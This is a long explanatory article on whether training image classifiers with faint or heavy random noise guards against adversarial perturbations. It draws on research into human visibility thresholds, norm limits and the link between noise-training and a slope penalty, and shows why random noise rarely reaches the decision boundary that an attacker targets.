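# Training image classifiers on noise people cannot see: what data augmentation does and does not guarantee against unseen perturbations

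## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to fix?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bus" or "ostrich". It receives the picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The length of that list is the input's dimension, d. For CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs that researchers use for quick experiments, d is 3,072 (32 by 32 pixels, three colours). For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it is 150,528. Each picture is a point in a d-dimensional space, which the classifier divides into labelled regions. To set the borders between regions, engineers collect labelled pictures, called the training data, and a computer adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until the classifier's labels match the ones supplied.

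Classifiers built this way score well on new pictures of the same kind, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that tiny changes to a picture can make them mislabel it. They randomly picked photographs that AlexNet, a neural network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, labelled correctly, and changed each one so slightly that a viewer can hardly tell the two versions apart. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their illustration an ostrich. Over 64 cases, the root-mean-square change per pixel value was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

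A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change its correct label. An adversarial example, a term introduced by Szegedy and colleagues, is an input altered by a small perturbation chosen to make the classifier err. Given a picture x and a wrong label, they searched for the shortest perturbation r that makes the classifier give x + r that label, while keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1. Finding the shortest r exactly is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they used an optimiser that balances the length of r against the network's loss on the wrong label. This method found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

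Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one small network fell to 0% accuracy under chosen perturbations that averaged 0.058 per pixel value. The same network made no errors under Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero) with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chosen perturbations also fooled a network trained separately on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations built against the first network and scaled to a size of 0.1 made the second err on 43% of the test digits, while random noise of that size made it err on 2.7%.

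*Adversarial Examples*, a 2024 post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives two reasons why these errors matter even if the classifier works on the pictures it will actually meet. Some systems have to handle input from people who want them to fail. Even without an attacker, the errors suggest that the classifier has learned something other than the concept its builders intended. Research on the question continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same puzzle of two pictures that look identical to people but get different labels.

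### The procedure and its appeal

The obvious remedy is to put noise into the training data.

1. Take each training picture and make many copies of it.
2. Add a small random number to every value of every copy, with fresh draws each time, all too faint for people to see.
3. Give each copy the label of the picture it came from.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together.

Data augmentation means making extra training examples from existing ones. Noise training is a form of augmentation that adds random noise, drawn without regard to the classifier. The noise is usually Gaussian, and its standard deviation, sigma, sets its strength. The practice is much older than adversarial examples. Signal-processing engineers added noise to their data to make their models more robust, and neural-network researchers adopted the practice early, warning that a badly chosen sigma can make a network worse.

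People ignore this noise, and it does not change the correct label, so a classifier trained on enough of it should learn to ignore it too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument more precise in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images typically store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to such a difference. They suggested teaching classifiers to ignore these differences by training on every point within the tolerance around each image, or on a large sample of those points, which is equivalent to adding noise. But they immediately doubted their own suggestion, calling such noise "very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples".

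Augmentation is also appealing because it has worked well elsewhere. For example, training a classifier on shifted copies of images helps it tolerate small shifts of the object. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people normally augment with changes they expect in the test images, such as shifts, while a perturbation computed against a particular network is very unlikely to occur naturally.

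### Invisible noise and heavy noise

Discussions of the remedy often confuse two versions of it. In the invisible-noise version, the trainer adds noise too faint for people to detect, so a copy looks the same as its original. In the heavy-noise version, the trainer raises sigma to just below the level at which people can no longer recognise the object. Psychologists have ways to measure the detection limit, which is far lower than the recognition limit.

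Szegedy and colleagues tested a classifier on digits with added Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. They describe the resulting digits as hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations chosen to cause errors brought accuracy to zero at a size of about 0.06, some sixteen times smaller.

A wide range of noise falls between the two limits, where people see it clearly but can still recognize the image. Some well-known experiments use noise in this range. Goodfellow and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value of an MNIST digit by up to 0.25, which anyone would notice. They justify this by arguing that a pixel in these images means roughly "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

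The two versions also rest on different arguments. A copy with invisible noise keeps its label because nothing has visibly changed, while a copy with heavy noise keeps it because a person would still give it that label. The second argument is close to the standard that *Adversarial Examples* proposes for robustness in general, which is that a change that flips the classifier's answer should also flip a person's. But heavy noise can make an image unrecognizable, and then the label no longer describes anything in it. Success on large disturbances also may not carry over to small ones. The MNIST figures give reason for doubt, although they come from networks that had not trained on noise.

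### Average case and worst case

Anyone who claims that a classifier is robust has to say against what. The statement of what an attacker may do is the threat model. Jia (2024), in *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, a lecture for a course at the University of Southern California, splits it into what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows (everything inside the classifier, or only its answers), and what the attacker wants (any error, or one particular wrong label). For perturbed images the permitted changes are the core of it. "Imperceptible" is not something a computer can check, so researchers replace it with a limit, ε, on the size of the perturbation. Two measures of size are common:

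- The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the perturbation over all its values, $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{r_1^2 + \dots + r_d^2}$.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$.

The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank perturbations differently. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by one brightness step, 1/255, gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 0.22. The same change to a 224 by 224 picture has the same L-infinity norm, but its L2 norm is about 1.5 because there are more values to add up. In the best-known illustration in the field, which Goodfellow and colleagues made and Jia reproduces, a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of roughly one brightness step changed a classifier's output from "panda" at 58% confidence to "gibbon" at 99%.

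The margin of a correctly classified picture is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. An attacker who can move the picture by at most ε succeeds if the margin is smaller than ε.

Noise training and attacks concern different quantities, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both from one object. Let E, the error set, be all the points at which the classifier is wrong. They assume throughout that a perturbed picture keeps the correct label of the clean one. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly altered picture is not an error:

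$$P_{x \sim q}[x \notin E]$$

Here q is the distribution of altered pictures, for instance photographs with Gaussian noise added. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean picture lies more than ε away from every error:

$$P_{x \sim p}[\mathrm{dist}(x, E) > \varepsilon]$$

Here p is the distribution of clean pictures, and dist(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest point of E. For a correctly classified picture, this distance is the margin.

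So corruption robustness depends on how often random noise causes an error, and adversarial robustness depends on whether any error exists within distance ε of the image. If one noisy copy in a million of a photograph gets the wrong label, corruption robustness for that photograph is 99.9999%. But if any of those errors lies within ε, the photograph still counts as a failure under attack. Training on random noise directly targets average accuracy, while a defender who faces an attacker needs the classifier to be right even in the worst case.

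Ford and colleagues argue that the average and worst cases are nevertheless closely tied. Suppose a classifier has a flat decision boundary and takes inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. If noisy copies of an image typically lie 5.54 from the original in L2 norm, and the classifier errs on 1% of them, then the nearest error is only about 0.23 away. This link gives some hope for noise training, since a classifier that makes fewer errors on noisy copies should also have its nearest error further away. How much further has to be measured by experiment.

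The attacker also has what Jia calls the "advantage of going second". The defender chooses the noise and trains the classifier first. Unlike weather or camera faults, the attacker then examines the finished classifier and searches for perturbations that the noise did not cover.

### A recurring suggestion

The idea has come up repeatedly, often from people new to the problem, and the answer has mostly been discouraging. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the Szegedy paper to a reading group in November 2014 and later posted his slides as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He reasoned that a training set is a finite number of points with big gaps around each one, and a program can learn to do well on those points regardless of what it does in the gaps. He suggested that perhaps one could add absolutely continuous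 noise, meaning noise that can take any value in a range, to every image each time it is used, but then objected in brackets, "Not enough, they use Gaussians".

It is unclear which experiment he had in mind. Szegedy and colleagues used Gaussian noise to test already trained networks, which is different from training on it. (His slides also give the noise in the 51% test as 0.1, while the paper's caption gives it as 1. The caption fits better with the paper's other results, in which noise of 0.1 caused at most 18% errors.) His aside is therefore weak evidence against noise training, though it shows how early the question arose.

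Szegedy and colleagues expected little from random alterations because they pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" around an image, hard to hit by random sampling but easy to find by optimisation. They also called the alterations then used in training statistically inefficient, because these are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training. They thought it would be more efficient to use alterations that respond to the classifier's current weaknesses, and adversarial training later developed from that idea.

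LessWrong commenters discussed several versions of the idea in Gondolinian's *Open thread, Jan. 12* (2015), while talking about a related failure in which networks label meaningless images with near-certainty. The commenter gwern first guessed that heavier data augmentation might already have fixed the problem in newer networks. JoshuaZ then proposed to "fuzz the images slightly" before the network sees them. By then gwern was more doubtful, and replied that fuzzing and other augmentation "aren't a fix", because the network in question already used some augmentation, and one can still generate more adversarial examples after adding the existing ones to the training data. Another commenter, ShardPhoenix, wondered about altering the image when the classifier is in use, much as people look at a thing from another angle. Nobody in the thread distinguished noise from other alterations or cited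 a test of noise alone.

By 2024 the proposal was being taught as an example of a defence not to rely on. In a lecture, Jia calls random noise within the attacker's limit "a naïve defense strategy", but grants that augmentation is often a good idea for other purposes. One slide plots the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong it is, across the permitted perturbations of a single picture. Augmentation samples a few points on the curve and misses the peak that an attacker would look for. A second simple defence is to attack the trained classifier once, add the resulting adversarial examples to the data and retrain. Jia rejects this too, because the attacker can then perturb in a different way. Shalizi had raised the same worry ten years earlier, when he asked whether such retraining was "just shifting around the adversarial examples".

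## Which noise can people not see, and can that limit guide training?

The invisible-noise version of the proposal requires knowing the largest sigma that people fail to notice. Psychologists have measured such limits, called detection thresholds, since the nineteenth century.

### How to measure what people notice

In a forced-choice experiment, a participant sees two pictures, one of them altered, and has to pick the altered one even when unsure. Participants must choose because people differ in how sure they want to be before they report seeing anything. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Over many trials, the share of correct answers rises with the strength of the alteration, along an S-shaped curve from 50% to nearly 100%. The detection threshold, also called the just-noticeable difference, is the strength at which the curve crosses a chosen level, often 75%.

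The chance of seeing a change rises gradually around the threshold. Someone who sees the change on half of the trials and guesses on the other half will score 75%. A trainer who wants noise that people practically never see therefore has to keep it well below the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the image. Busy texture, such as grass or fur, hides noise that would stand out against a clear sky, an effect known as masking. Contrast and brightness matter too, and a small change can look larger in a dark region than in a bright one. Visibility also depends on spatial frequency, which is how finely a pattern alternates between light and dark, measured in cycles per degree of the visual field. Eyes are most sensitive to patterns of a few cycles per degree and much less sensitive to finer ones.

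Viewing distance therefore matters. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, seated people 61 cm from a screen, where a picture 15 cm wide filled about 14 degrees of their view. If such a picture is 224 pixels wide, the finest pattern it can hold has about 8 cycles per degree. From twice as far away, the same pattern has about 16 and is harder to see. Viewing time also matters. Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture for about 63 milliseconds and then covered it with a burst of high-contrast patterns, which gives a viewer far less information than a long look.

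In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured just-noticeable differences for ten patterns of change in three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat), each 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a pattern step by step until the picture first looked different from the original. The team recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. The method is looser than forced choice because each participant decides what counts as a difference. Participants could also flip back to the original, which someone inspecting a suspicious picture usually cannot do.

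Two of the ten patterns were adversarial perturbations computed against a neural network, and these look much like faint noise over the whole picture. Participants noticed one of them on the macaw at a median L2 norm of 1,049, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 255. That is a typical change of about 2 brightness steps per value, or 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median for the other pattern, on the panda, works out to about 4 steps, or 0.016. Sen and colleagues did not test Gaussian noise, but it probably becomes visible at a similar size, so a sigma of about 0.01 is a fair first guess for the limit of the invisible-noise version. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet averaged 0.0065, a little below that estimate. A sigma of 0.1, a common choice in experiments, is roughly ten times that estimate.

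### Why one norm cannot stand for visibility

A trainer would like to replace "invisible" with "norm below ε". Sen and colleagues found a neat way to test this for every norm of the usual family at once. The p-norm of a perturbation r is

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and the L2 norm is the case p = 2. If a perturbation changes s values, each by the same amount a, the formula reduces to $a\,s^{1/p}$. Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount then have equal norms whatever p is. If any p-norm tracked visibility, people would notice both at the same a.

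Changes to the same number of values became noticeable at different numbers of steps. On the cat, a change to 288 red values became noticeable at a median of 62 steps when the values were scattered at random, and 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. On the panda, a change to the red value of 288 scattered pixels became noticeable at 57.5 steps, and a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values, became noticeable at 31.

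Patterns that cover the whole picture also differ in how large they can be before people notice them. On the macaw picture, participants noticed the adversarial pattern at an L2 norm of 1,049, but they did not notice a change that pulled every value towards mid-grey until its norm reached about 4,402. An L2 limit strict enough to keep the adversarial pattern invisible therefore rules out many shifts towards grey that people would not see.

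In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) instead tested whether people could still name the object in a picture. They assigned each of 399 participants to see unaltered pictures, pictures altered to fool only a classifier, or pictures altered to fool people as well. They kept both kinds of alteration to about the same norm. The L0 norm in the table is the number of pixels changed.

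| Limit on the change | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct when the change targets only the classifier | Correct when the change targets people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L2 row, the two altered sets are exactly the same distance from the originals, yet people's accuracy differs by 32 percentage points. These limits allow large changes. An L2 norm of 6 on a CIFAR-10 picture is an average change of about 0.11 per value, which is far above the detection threshold. The study therefore measures whether people can still recognise the pictures, and provides little evidence about whether they can see the changes.

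Two pictures can also look alike when the L2 distance between them is large. Sharif and colleagues point to two CIFAR-10 pictures that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. People see the same dog and the same horse, but the L2 distance from the originals is at least 15.8, well over twice the limit at which the misleading pictures in the table confused people. A small norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

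In such comparisons, random noise is unusually harmless for its size. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm, spread over a 224 by 224 picture, has a sigma of only about 0.05 and leaves the goldfinch plain to see.

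### Recognition as the limit

The recognition limit, which the heavy-noise version relies on, is also gradual. At some noise strength 80% of people still name the object correctly, and at a higher strength 50% do. An ordinary training label doesn't reflect this decline and stays at 100% "dog" up to the strongest noise used in training.

Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, tested labels that become less confident the more a picture is altered. A heavily altered picture of a dog might be labelled "dog" at 80%, with the remaining 20% spread over the other classes. Earlier researchers had done this for randomly cropped pictures, guided by data on how well people recognise partly hidden objects. Siedel and colleagues extended the method to noise, erased patches and many other alterations. They could set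 the label's confidence to people's accuracy at each strength of an alteration where published experiments had measured it. They also tried substitutes, such as another classifier's accuracy and simple formulas.

For noise they fitted a formula to one of the human experiments:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - 0.7\,\varphi^2$$

Here φ is the strength of the noise on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated as the noise's standard deviation times the share of the picture it covers. The label's confidence falls to 82.5% at φ = 0.5 and to 30% at φ = 1.

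Weakening the labels brought only small gains for noise. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained with Gaussian noise over the whole picture scored 91.7% with ordinary labels and 91.8% with weakened ones, and both scored 83.3% on a standard set of 19 random corruptions. When the noise filled only a square patch but was up to ten times stronger, weakened labels raised accuracy from 94.3% to 94.8%, and accuracy on the corruptions from 81.4% to 82.7%. The formula may explain why weakened labels made so little difference when noise covered the whole picture. If that noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.1, the label never falls below 99%, so the two kinds of training are nearly the same. For the patches, the label can fall to about 74%.

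The benefit disappeared when Siedel and colleagues combined alterations. They used TrivialAugment, a popular augmentation method that picks one of 14 kinds of alteration at random for each picture. Classifiers trained this way scored 96.55% on CIFAR-10 with labels based on human recognition data and 96.62% with ordinary labels, a difference well within the variation between runs. In another test, the team used a fixed formula in place of human data. As they added the kinds of alteration one at a time, the advantage shrank and then reversed.

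Combining augmentation methods gave a similar result. On CIFAR-10, adding random crops, erased patches and patches of noise to TrivialAugment improved accuracy on corrupted images by 4.2 points with ordinary labels and 3.7 with weakened ones. Siedel and colleagues suggest that a varied mixture already keeps the classifier from overfitting. They also note that the reductions in label strength multiply when one picture is altered several times, which can leave the label too weak for the classifier to learn much from it.

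They acknowledge a cruder flaw in their labels, which lower confidence by the same amount for every picture at a given noise strength, even though a large plain object stays recognizable under noise that would hide a small detailed one. They also tested only random corruptions. Whether labels of this kind help against deliberately chosen perturbations is an open question.

### Are people a sound standard?

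Both versions of the proposal assume that people are right where classifiers are wrong. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by trying to fool people with perturbations built for machines. They computed the perturbations against ten neural networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. Participants could see the changes, which were up to 32 brightness steps, but the object was still obvious to anyone with time to look. Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for a fraction of a second and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

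Any visible disturbance might cause mistakes, so the researchers also showed each picture with its perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. In another test, the picture belonged to neither of the classes participants could choose, such as an aeroplane in a session about cats and dogs. Participants chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance.

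Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the size of the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, which describes an experiment with the same numbers of participants and apparently the same data. The proper perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped ones (95% confidence interval). In a separate group with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%. Some of this may be because a perturbation of 32 steps can hide the part of the picture that tells a cat from a dog.

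The main experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps, and set no time limit. Just under 400 people took part in each of three experiments. They saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose which looked more like a given object, such as a cat, even if both showed an omelette. In the most convincing design, the researchers pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked about cats in some blocks and trucks in others. People's choices shifted with the question, which would not happen if they were just picking the cleaner picture.

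With a perturbation of 2 steps, people in that experiment chose the version it favoured on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. Across all four perturbation sizes, people chose the favoured version about 5 to 7 points more often than chance. When participants only had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors, even at 16 steps.

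Other researchers doubt how similarly people and machines respond to adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people agree only weakly with networks about these images, and that agreement drops to near chance when experimenters control for the choice of images and possible answers. Much of the remaining agreement looked like educated guessing from superficial features such as colour. This criticism mainly concerns earlier experiments with striking, often artificial images, and part of it doesn't apply to the paired design of Veerabadran and colleagues. But the effect they found is small, and it appears as a preference between two odd options.

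People almost always still name the object correctly after noise this small is added, so the noisy copy should keep its original label in training. However, changes of this size can still slightly sway people's judgment of an image when someone chooses them deliberately.

### Classifiers that ignore too much

A classifier that gives the same answer to every picture is perfectly robust to noise but useless. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use this extreme case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* to introduce excessive invariance, in which a picture's true label changes but the classifier's answer does not. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example.

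One of their examples is a classifier that takes literally the "ink" or "no ink" view of MNIST pixels that Goodfellow and colleagues had relied on, rounding every pixel to black or white before it classifies the digit. Rounding removes most small perturbations, but it can also remove real differences, making a picture that people read as a one identical to a picture that they read as a four.

To produce such failures, they take a digit and search the training data for one of another class that lies close to it once shifted or rotated. They move the first digit towards the second within the permitted norm, then ask people what the result shows. The same five researchers developed the attack further in the 2020 paper and counted it a success when more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label. The automated attack succeeded on 21% of digits with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 and on 37%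 with a limit of 0.4. Editing by hand with the 0.4 limit succeeded on 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues then gave these digits to a classifier that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by the automated attack and 12% of those altered by hand. The classifier kept its original answer, as the proof guaranteed, even though the digit had turned into a different one.

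A limit of 0.4 allows highly visible changes, but the problem also occurs with smaller limits. Tramèr and colleagues found that even MNIST classifiers hardened against changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to this attack than undefended ones. They trace the problem partly to the data, because some features in a standard dataset predict the label well and withstand large perturbations but aren't the ones people use. Training for robustness can push a classifier towards these features. They also argue that data augmentation could reduce both kinds of failure.

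None of these classifiers learned from random noise alone. Noise training probably carries less of this risk, because random noise almost never turns a three into a five. A classifier can label most noisy threes correctly without giving the same answer at every point around each original three.

### Writing "imperceptible" down as a set

Training on invisible noise requires a rule for which perturbations to include, and a small enough norm limit will do. With a sigma well under 0.01, or an L-infinity limit of about one brightness step, nearly every allowed perturbation is invisible and every label is correct. But such a limit excludes slight rotations, gentle shifts in contrast and any other change that people overlook despite its large norm. Sharif and colleagues also warn that a limit low enough to rule out every change that could mislead people may exclude many of the attacks that work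 on classifiers.

A better measure of distance than a norm might capture more of what people see. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected people's ratings of adversarial images in a public database and used them to test fifteen existing measures of image quality as replacements for norms. One popular measure, structural similarity, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern. It can fail badly. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, the result scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original, while the original with some noise added scored only 0.87.

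Distances computed inside a neural network have a mixed record of predicting what people notice. Sen and colleagues tried one based on a network's last hidden layer, and it fitted their thresholds worse than plain norms did. The 3-norm was the best of the measures they tried, but even that varied a good deal from one pattern to the next. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a much better result for LPIPS, a learned distance. A version based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with how easily people noticed adversarial examples. The two results are compatible because the correlation compares seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, and a measure can rank those well but still be inaccurate for a change around a cat's eyes. Researchers have found LPIPS good enough to train classifiers against it.

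Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always places two pictures with the same true label closer together than two pictures with different labels is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure and one labeled example of each class, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

That proof concerns labels, so it is a problem for the heavy-noise version, where the set should contain every change that leaves the object recognisable. The invisible-noise version requires less. A trainer can write down a set of changes that people do not see, provided the set is small enough that none of them would be visible even in the part of any picture where noise is easiest to see. Nobody has written down the set of all invisible changes, which would differ between pictures, screens and viewers.

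## What does training on random noise change in a classifier?

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that when random noise is this faint, training on many noisy copies of the images amounts to adding a penalty to the loss that training minimises. The penalty grows with how sharply the network's output responds to changes in its input.

### Noise as a penalty on steepness

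Suppose a network has a single output y(x) for a picture x, and the correct value t is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. Training minimises the squared error, (y − t)², averaged over the training pictures. We then add a noise vector ξ to x, where the d values of ξ are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

1. Close to x, the output is roughly its value at x plus a slope term and a bending term:
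$$y(x+\xi) \approx y + g\cdot\xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^\top H\,\xi$$
Here g is the gradient, the list of the output's slopes with respect to each of the d input values, and H holds the second derivatives.
2. Subtract t, square, and keep only terms with at most two factors of ξ:
$$(y-t)^2 + 2(y-t)\,g\cdot\xi + (g\cdot\xi)^2 + (y-t)\,\xi^\top H\,\xi$$
3. Average over the noise. Single factors of ξ average to zero, and so do products of two different values, while the square of each value averages to σ²:
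$$(y-t)^2 + \sigma^2\|g\|^2 + \sigma^2\,(y-t)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$
The symbol tr H stands for the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input value.
4. Drop the last term. At the end of training, the best possible output for a picture is the average of the right answers for pictures like it, give or take an amount of order σ². The difference y − t therefore averages to something of order σ², which makes the last term of order σ⁴.

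What remains is the ordinary error plus the penalty:

$$(y-t)^2 + \sigma^2\|g\|^2$$

(Bishop puts a factor of ½ in front of the whole error, so his penalty has one too. His printed version of the last term in step 3 is half what the algebra gives, but nothing depends on it because the term drops out.)

Steps 1 and 2 require noise small enough that slope and bending describe the output well. Step 4 requires a network flexible enough to produce the best output, a lot of data, and training that reaches the minimum. For a linear classifier, H is zero, so the result is exact at any noise level.

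At σ = 1/255, one brightness step, σ² is only about 0.000015. Suppose the network's output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, a slope of 10. If its output for a dog is 1 and the label changes at 0.5, the margin is 0.05. The penalty for this slope is 100 × 0.000015, or 0.0015, while a completely wrong answer has a loss of 1. A slope of 1 would widen the margin tenfold, to 0.5, and remove almost all of the penalty. But if the steeper slope gets just two more pictures in a thousand right, it lowers the average loss by 0.002, so training will favor it.

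With σ = 0.25, the factor is 0.0625, about 4,000 times larger. The formula gives a penalty of 6.25 for a slope of 10, more than the largest possible squared error. The approximation doesn't hold for noise this heavy, but such noise clearly discourages steep slopes much more than lighter noise does.

Most image classifiers train on a different measure of error, cross-entropy, which Bishop also treats. There the penalty becomes

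$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\|g\|^2}{y(1-y)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,y(1-y)\,\|\nabla a\|^2$$

where a is the raw score that the network converts into the probability y. The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.001 when it is 99.9% sure. A confident network therefore pays next to nothing for a steep score, and networks are confident about most of their training pictures.

The penalty is an average over every possible draw of the noise, so it describes the effect of infinitely many noisy copies. Using more copies only brings training closer to that effect.

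### Most of a random draw points the wrong way

A linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, for a picture x and chooses the label by the score's sign, so its decision boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise along w changes the score, and the rest moves the picture parallel to the boundary.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, but its component along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of only σ. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 1/255, the noise has a length of about 0.22, and its component along w is typically about 0.004. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the length rises to 1.5, but the component along w stays at about 0.004. An attacker can put a perturbation of the same length entirely along w, which moves the image about 55 times as far in that direction as typical noise does for the small image, and 388 times as far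 for the large one.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a formal version of this in *Robustness of classifiers*. They studied how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. For a linear classifier, that distance is, with high probability and up to constant factors, √d times the margin. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise when the classifier's weights are random.

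Fawzi and colleagues describe the result as a benefit, since a classifier can tolerate ordinary noise even on pictures very near a border. But it also makes training on noise less effective, because the noisy copies hardly ever reach the border that training is supposed to move.

They also studied an attacker who can search for the worst perturbation only among combinations of m random directions. The distance to an error then falls to √(d/m) times the margin, which is 10 times the margin when m is 1% of d. They tested this prediction on four networks, including two trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. For m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the measured distances were on average within 10% of the prediction. They then allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, which left m at about 1/228 of d, and still found an invisible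 pattern of words that made a network err. A perturbation can therefore be mostly random and still cause an error if an attacker chooses the small part that isn't random.

### Reading a margin off an error rate

For a flat border, the rate of errors under noise fixes the margin exactly. Noise causes an error when its component along w exceeds the margin. That component follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the error rate μ is the area of the curve's tail beyond the margin. Ford and colleagues write the relation as

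$$\mathrm{dist}(x, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function: it converts a tail area into a number of standard deviations. A tail of 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations out. With σ = 0.1, this gives the distance of 0.23 in their CIFAR-10 example, where a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away. The dimension doesn't appear in the formula at all. It only sets how far away the noisy copies are.

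The formula can also convert a target margin into an error rate under noise. The table gives the error rate that a linear classifier with a margin of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would have under noise.

| Sigma | Length of a typical draw (CIFAR-10) | Margin in units of sigma | Error rate at a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (plainly visible) | 13.9 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |
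| 0.01 (about the limit of visibility) | 0.55 | 50 | about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ |
| 1/255 (one brightness step) | 0.22 | 127.5 | about 10⁻³⁵³⁰ |

At a sigma of 0.25, a trainer can estimate the error rate from a few thousand noisy copies of a picture and watch it fall towards the target. At a sigma of 1/255, which is one brightness step, the target rate is too small to distinguish from zero by sampling. Even a billion copies without an error would only show that the border is at least about 6 standard deviations away, a margin of 0.024. Around one CIFAR-10 picture that Ford and colleagues examined, a search found an error at a distance of 0.159. That is 40 standard deviations at this noise level, so if the border is roughly flat, the noise would never reveal the error.

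Training with invisible noise leaves almost no mistakes to correct from very early on. Once the decision boundary is a few hundredths away from an image, the classifier labels practically every noisy copy correctly, and only the tiny slope penalty still pushes the boundary outwards.

### Faint patterns survive the noise

A classifier may also have a good reason to be sensitive to changes that people cannot see. Suppose dog pictures carry a faint pattern that adds an amount a to some pixel values and subtracts a from the others, and cat pictures carry the reverse. No single pixel gives much away. But a classifier can multiply each value by +1 or −1 to match the pattern, add them all up and divide by √d. The pattern then contributes a√d to the total and the noise contributes σ, so the pattern stands out from the noise by a factor of

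$$\frac{a\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}$$

With a pattern of one brightness step and noise of the same size, this ratio is 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224 by 224 picture. Raising sigma to 0.1 lowers the ratios to 2.2 and 15, but even at 2.2, the sign of the total gives the right class for about 98.5% of noisy copies. But an attacker can erase the pattern by changing every value by one brightness step, and can reverse it by changing every value by two.

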